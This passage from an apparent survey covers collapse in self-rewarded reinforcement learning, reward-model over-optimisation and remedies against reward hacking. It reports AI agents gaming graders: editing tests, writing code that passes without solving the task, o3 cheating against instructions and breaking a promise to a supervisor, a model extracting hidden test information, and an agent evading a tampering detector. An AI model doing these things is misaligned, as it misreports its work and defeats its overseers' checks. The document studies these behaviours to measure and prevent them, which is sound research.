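*Checking the Checkers* calls the question open, because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. It is less disputed that a study needs a run with random rewards on the same model, and preferably a test newer than the model, to credit a gain to self-agreement. For example, He and colleagues picked 32 problems for which almost all of the model's majority votes were wrong, and training on those votes still improved the model's scores on AIME 2024 and another competition set.

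### Attempts to prevent collapse

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1 per cent of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Scores on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same time. Early stopping preserves the early gain but can't extend it, and it uses the labelled problems as an outside check.

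In another experiment, the original model voted on every DAPO problem before training began, and those votes served as fixed labels throughout. Training was much more stable than with votes from the changing model and reached about the same accuracy. But the original model's mistakes remain in the labels. If 30 per cent of the labels are wrong, a policy that earns a perfect reward gets 30 per cent of the problems wrong.

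Freezing the evaluator had the opposite effect in Zhao and colleagues' work. When the original model calculated self-certainty throughout, the policy learned at around update 100 to add a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current policy calculated the score. The difference is probably due to what was frozen. With a stored vote, only one answer to each question is rewarded, so the policy has nothing else to exploit. A frozen scorer assigns a number to any text, so the policy can search for text that scores too high. Updating the scorer prevented this exploit, but performance still declined in Zhang and colleagues' runs, which also updated the scorer.

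Shafayat and colleagues tested a curriculum that kept only the easiest third of DAPO, either the problems the original model solved most often or those on which its answers agreed most. The second method needs no labels. Neither version collapsed in three passes, or roughly 1,100 updates, and both scored about as well as training on all of DAPO with correct answers. Qwen3-14B-Base did not collapse on the easy problems either, but the reward quickly rose to about 0.9, which left little to learn from. The researchers expected that collapse could still happen with more training.

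Other methods make it harder for a model to earn reward by agreeing with itself. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes the label for a question from the model's answers to a rephrased version. On three Qwen models, the accuracy of the votes stayed stable with this method but fell sharply with ordinary majority voting. A model that answered 1 to every question would still agree with itself on the rephrased version, so the method makes this collapse harder to reach but still rewards it. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as the label only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers.

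Verified answers could remove the incentive to collapse. Suppose they determine the reward on a fraction q of the problems, and self-agreement determines it on the rest. A model that always answers 1 gets an average reward of about 1 − q. A model that agrees with itself 70 per cent of the time and is right half the time gets 0.7(1 − q) + 0.5q, which is higher only if q is above 0.375. Once that model settles on one answer to each question, it gets (1 − q) + 0.5q, so even a small q makes the constant answer worse.

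Shafayat and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both left such mixtures to future work. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes close by using an outside tool to check answers, so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote. If six answers are wrong and four are right, and each verified answer counts as three votes, the right answer wins 12 to 6.

### How long training stays stable

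In the most thorough test of stability, He et al. tuned five self-generated rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even with the most stable combination of settings they found, majority voting on DAPO collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or about four passes through the data.

Update counts are hard to compare across studies because batch sizes differ. He and colleagues' most stable run processed about 70,000 questions, counting repeats, before it collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 questions, and Zhang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-3B did best at the 20-update check, after about 2,600.

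Whether training collapses depends more on the number of different questions than on how often each is repeated. In runs of 600 updates, with 32 questions per update, He and colleagues' model stayed stable when it trained on a set of 32 or 128 questions but collapsed with 512 or more. It saw each question 600 times in the set of 32 and fewer than 40 times in the set of 512. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set the model soon gives the same answer every time it sees a question. All its answers to that question then earn the same reward, so training more or less stops. This may be why training on a few dozen test questions has looked much safer than training on thousands.

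The result also depends on the starting model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), every model except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed under prolonged training with majority votes or self-certainty as the reward. That model remained stable with majority votes but collapsed after about 200 updates with self-certainty, though it was still improving after 80 in Zhang and colleagues' test.

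Researchers can't yet reliably predict when such training will work. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question as unsettled, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is no formal account of when a model's own labels are reliable.

He and colleagues trained seven models on majority votes with deliberately aggressive settings and counted the updates before the accuracy of the reward fell below 1 per cent. The counts ranged from 14 to 195. The models that took longest to collapse also tended to gain most from ordinary training on correct answers. The test needs no labels and used less than a fifth as many tokens as ordinary training of all seven models, so a developer could use it to choose which model to train.

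## Separate graders and the models trained against them

Training on self-agreement can collapse because the policy produces its own reward. A separate grader, such as a frozen reward model or a set of software tests, removes that cause, since training the policy no longer changes the reward for a given answer. But training can still push the policy towards answers that the grader overrates. If the policy works on a computer that also holds the grader's files, it may be able to change the grader too.

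### Over-optimising a frozen reward model

A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and developers often freeze it before they train the policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a policy can be optimised against such a model before its answers get worse. Human scores for every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the labels to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

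They tried reinforcement learning and a simpler method, best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest. In both cases they measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence, the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the new policy's answers y, where π₀ is the original policy. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

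best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects how quickly true quality rises at first, and β reflects how much the proxy's errors lower it later. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = exp(α/β − 1).

If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true score under best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so it reaches the peak at about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, d is 3.16 and the true score has fallen to 1.16, even though the chosen answer's proxy score is higher than before.

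Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error, so the formulas describe the curves without explaining them. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using results for up to 1,000 answers, also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Random errors alone need not make the true score fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent Gaussian noise, and true scores are also Gaussian. An answer that the proxy rates x points above average is then, on average, better than average by

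x × Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of each extra point in the proxy score reflects better answers, so the policy gets too much credit but still improves. The gold scores fell, so either the noise had a different distribution or the proxies had systematic errors that optimisation could exploit.

Larger proxies and more data both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but making four passes through the same data did not change it. The gold scores of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, although the larger policy might be expected to exploit the proxy faster.

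The usual precaution is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the settings they used.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies DPO and related methods, which train directly on preference pairs. It uses GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality. The reinforcement-learning formula again fitted the results well, though a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Correcting for answer length did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

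### How far the preference data can support training

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how over-optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true quality of answers is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If a policy may move a divergence K from its starting point and the data contain M comparisons, its true gain can be at most

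σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on data comes from a simple count. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others. Even a policy that always picked the best relevant answer among them could gain only what the highest of that many random draws would give.

When p = 1, the gain is at most 3.9σ from a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ from a million, so a thousand times as much data raises the maximum by less than 40 per cent. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), moving the policy further cannot raise the maximum gain and risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

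Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted form accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in performance and fitted significantly better than linear or square-root growth. As in the 2022 study, a reward model was used in place of people, so the results don't show how human inconsistency beyond simple random noise would change the rule.

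Aouad and colleagues also cite work in which ensembles of reward models, or deliberately pessimistic scores, reduced over-optimisation. An ensemble can lower an answer's score when its members disagree, but this does not help when they all overrate the answer, as Zhou's panel of three judges did.

### Changing the tests and exploiting their gaps

An agent that writes code can game software tests, as it can a reward model, even though a program either passes or fails. The agent can often read the tests, and sometimes edit them. It can inflate its score by changing the grader, much as H59 edited Eurisko's credit record, or by writing code that passes without doing the task. Access controls can prevent changes to the grader, but catching code that passes without doing the task requires better tests.

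*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, reported both kinds of behaviour in o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. An early version of o3 tried to cheat in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, at about 30 per cent of runs, and on one task it appeared in every run. The model could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which may explain much of the difference. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and the model worked with different supporting software.

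The model received no reward in these evaluations, so any credit inflation would have occurred in earlier training. METR treats the cheating as a sign of what that training had taught the model.

Misunderstanding does not explain all the cases. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans fitted the user's intentions, it answered no every time. On one task, telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect, and it still cheated in most of the 20 runs. When the prompt presented the same task as helping scientists with real research, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

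In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) counted cheating without having to interpret each run. They altered the tests for ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. For example, a description might imply that the answer is 2 while the test requires 3. They told the models to follow the description and not to modify the tests, so any model that passed must have broken its instructions.

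GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of these tasks when they came from SWE-bench, which uses repairs to real software projects, but only 2.9 per cent when they came from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. In another version, the altered test appeared alongside the original and contradicted both it and the description. On the SWE-bench tasks in this version, GPT-5 passed 54 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 and o3 passed 49. These results are more convincing because a single altered test could reasonably suggest that the description is out of date, but no consistent reading of the task satisfies two contradictory tests.

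On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated by editing the tests in more than 79 per cent of their passing attempts. GPT-5 and o3 cheated using a mixture of four methods, three of which left the tests unchanged.

### What the protections stopped

Making the tests read-only stops the model from editing them, just as Lenat stopped Eurisko from changing part of its own code. Zhong and colleagues did this by restoring the original tests before scoring. The models did about as well on the ordinary tasks as they had with tests they could edit, and Opus 4.1 cheated much less because it had relied mainly on editing the tests. The models could still pass by exploiting gaps in the tests.

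Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing. This is partly due to the benchmark's design, because a model is unlikely to produce the wrong answer a test requires if it can't see the test. Hidden tests should still help with real tasks, because a solution written to fit a few visible cases will often fail on others. But the models did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks when they couldn't see the tests, perhaps because tests specify details that a description leaves out.

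The wording of the prompt had a surprisingly large effect, given METR's results. On contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, even the loosest prompts told the models not to modify the tests, yet GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85 per cent of the time. When the strictest prompt told them to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 to 1 per cent, and o3's fell to 33 per cent.

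Perhaps a model needs something acceptable to do instead of cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by asking for human help, the cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for o3. The option had much less effect on Opus 4.1. METR's instructions mostly forbade cheating, and its tasks could be done honestly, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

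Feedback can also increase cheating. Letting models submit several times raised the cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33 to 38 per cent, while the average pass rate on ordinary ones rose from 80 to 83 per cent. A second language model that looked for cheating caught 86 to 89 per cent of it on the LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42 to 65 per cent on the more complex SWE-bench tasks.

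Newer models still need these protections. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's later evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In one standard set-up, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested. The model tried to extract information about a hidden test suite through its intermediate submissions. Hiding a grader therefore gives less protection if the agent can query it repeatedly.

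### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

The protections so far try to keep the agent away from the grader. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) examines how to train an agent that can always interfere with its feedback. It proposes requesting feedback on one action while the agent carries out another.

The method uses approval instead of ordinary reward. At each step a supervisor scores an action according to how good its long-term consequences would be, so the agent only has to maximise its current score. Suppose the agent is in state s:

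1. It samples an action a from its policy and carries it out.
2. It independently samples a second action k, the query, from the same policy.
3. The supervisor gives k an approval score δ(s, k).
4. The agent receives δ(s, k) + c, where c is any corruption caused by the state that a produced.
5. Training updates the policy using the received score, but only for k:

θ ← θ + α[δ(s, k) + c]∇log π(k|s)

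The corruption c may depend on a in any way, as long as it does not depend on k. Because a and k are independent samples, the average contribution of the corruption separates into two factors:

E[c∇log π(k|s)] = E[c] × E[∇log π(k|s)] = E[c] × 0 = 0

The second factor is zero for the same reason that a baseline does not bias a policy gradient. In ordinary training, a and k are the same action, so high values of c coincide with the actions that caused them, and the product does not separate into two factors.

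For example, suppose an agent can work, which deserves an approval of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score arrives. It currently does each half the time. Let θ be the parameter that makes tampering more likely, so that ∇log π is +0.5 for tampering and −0.5 for working. The four equally likely cases are:

| Action taken | Action queried | Score received | Score × ∇log π |
|---|---|---|---|
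| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | +5.0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 | −5.5 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Work | Work | 1 | −0.5 |

The average is −0.25, so training makes tampering less likely, exactly as it would with clean feedback. In ordinary training, only the first and last rows occur, and the average is +2.25. But decoupling makes the updates much noisier, because individual values still range from −5.5 to +5.

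### The REALab experiments

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where feedback takes a physical form. The distance between two blocks stores the agent's score, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each, then unlocks a door to reach a large apple worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the received feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

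| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a learned tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent received its reward directly rather than through the blocks, so it had nothing to gain by moving them. Its 6 per cent is therefore roughly the rate of accidental moves. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval matched that rate.

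Much of the improvement came from approval alone. With Q-learning, approval reduced tampering from 78 to 26 per cent, and decoupling reduced it to 12. An approval agent maximises only its current score, so it has no reason to walk over to the blocks in order to tamper later. It tampered when it happened to pass them on the way to the apples. Decoupling removed most of this tampering, though with policy gradients decoupling barely changed the return.

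The tampering detector was a neural network that estimated the probability of tampering, and its output served as a penalty. In an earlier test, it caught all tampering by a trained agent it had not seen before. But a new agent trained against the detector learned to move the blocks in a way the detector did not recognise, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. Similarly, METR suggests that when a monitor finds a language model exploiting the scoring function, developers should repair the function instead of punishing the model, because punishment also rewards cheating that the monitor misses.

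### Where decoupled approval can fail

The proof requires tampering to shift every score equally. Uesato and colleagues say this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions might raise only their own scores. For instance, an agent might persuade its supervisor that persuading supervisors is good.

Suppose that tampering in the earlier example adds 10 only when the query is also about tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, the average update becomes

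p(1 − p)(10p − 1)

This is positive when p is above 0.1, so training makes tampering more likely. Below 0.1, training makes tampering less likely, because the agent seldom tampers while asking about tampering. Ordinary training gives 9p(1 − p), which makes tampering more likely at any probability. Decoupling can therefore help even when its main assumption fails, if tampering starts out rare. Uesato and colleagues suspected that something like this might hold in general but did not prove it.

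Accurate approval may be harder to obtain. In the experiments, it came from a network that had already learned the task from the true reward, and training took roughly 100 million steps. A human supervisor could answer only a tiny fraction of that many queries and would have to judge the long-term effects of actions nobody had carried out.

Tests fit the method poorly for a related reason. Checking whether a program passes requires running it, and the program could interfere with the tests while it runs. A grader that only reads the program avoids this, but the program might still mislead it.

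### Whether training teaches models to follow the grader

A model trained against a well-protected grader might learn to do the task, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards. Neither has to involve credit inflation. Both produce the same behaviour whenever the grader is right, so nobody can tell from those scores which one the model learned. The behaviour differs when the grader is wrong or absent.

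Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research call the second tendency reward-seeking. They define it as how strongly a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. A model that has learned one trick for passing tests is not necessarily reward-seeking in this sense.

To measure it, they changed those beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals implying that the grader preferred one way of writing code and that users preferred another. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. If R(G, U′) is how often a model uses a feature when the grader supposedly wants it and users don't, and R(G′, U) is how often it does so in the opposite case, the measure is

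Δ = logit R(G, U′) − logit R(G′, U)

where logit x = log[x/(1 − x)]. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The opposing preference matters because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too. In early tests without this contrast, the method could not tell which authority a model had learned to please.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please every time. On three other kinds of task, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this error to weak training of that model.

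They then applied it to four saved versions of o3 from a single capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Over 14 coding evaluations, they compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Later versions sided with the grader more. When they compared two authorities other than the grader, the results changed little across versions, which makes it less likely that the later versions had simply absorbed the documents better. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

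The effect was largest in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Δ |
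|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87 per cent is close to the late version's rate before it read any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. The belief that the grader valued honesty changed its behaviour. A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern.

Models trained to cheat on tests also followed the grader's preferences more closely. On one feature of coding style, an ordinary copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a copy trained to cheat shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the corresponding shifts were 2 and 15 points.

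Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from inside Anthropic's models. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was thinking about a grader when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which suggests that the representation helped the model earn reward and was more than a by-product of training.

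The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The o3 results come from one training run at one company, so it is too early to say how common reward-seeking is or how much training produces it.

### Why varied training might favour it

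Different amounts and kinds of training could explain why the results for o3 and Olmo differ. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task equally. A habit that helps with only one of them earns extra credit in 1 per cent of episodes, while reasoning about what the grader will reward could earn it in all of them. In the mathematical model, enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it starts out very rare.

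Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more formal account of which traits spread during training. It too predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Neither prediction settles whether varied training caused the difference between o3 and Olmo, since the two models differ in many other ways.

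A trait can also spread without earning its credit. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this using the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If z is how strongly an answer shows a trait, and w is the answer's new probability divided by its old one, the average level of the trait changes by

Cov(w, z) + E[wΔz]

The first term, selection, covers answers with the trait becoming more or less common. The second covers changes in the trait within the same answers, which can happen when z measures the model's internal activity.

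Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and a certain phrase appears in 60 per cent of the correct answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. If training raises accuracy to 80 per cent by making correct answers more common, the phrase's frequency rises from 50 to 56 per cent, whether or not it helped. The phrase gains in the same way as free riders in the bucket brigade, and GRPO makes this easy because it gives every token in an answer equal credit.

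The experiment trained a model with GRPO on GSM8K and tracked three features of its internal activity. Selection moved each feature in the direction of its correlation with reward at the start of training, but that correlation alone did not determine the size of the change. Three features are a small sample, and none was a form of reward-seeking. If reward-seeking spreads the same way, though, a protected grader would not necessarily prevent it. A model that correctly predicts an accurate grader's judgments earns full reward, so its reward-seeking would still be correlated with success.

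Højmark and colleagues cite studies by MacDiarmid and colleagues and others in which training on overt cheating led to worse behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy. It changes the training instructions to bring them closer to what the grader rewards, so that the model has less reason to treat the two as different targets. This reduced the bad behaviour in some of this work, but a later study found that it can still lead to undesirable generalisation.
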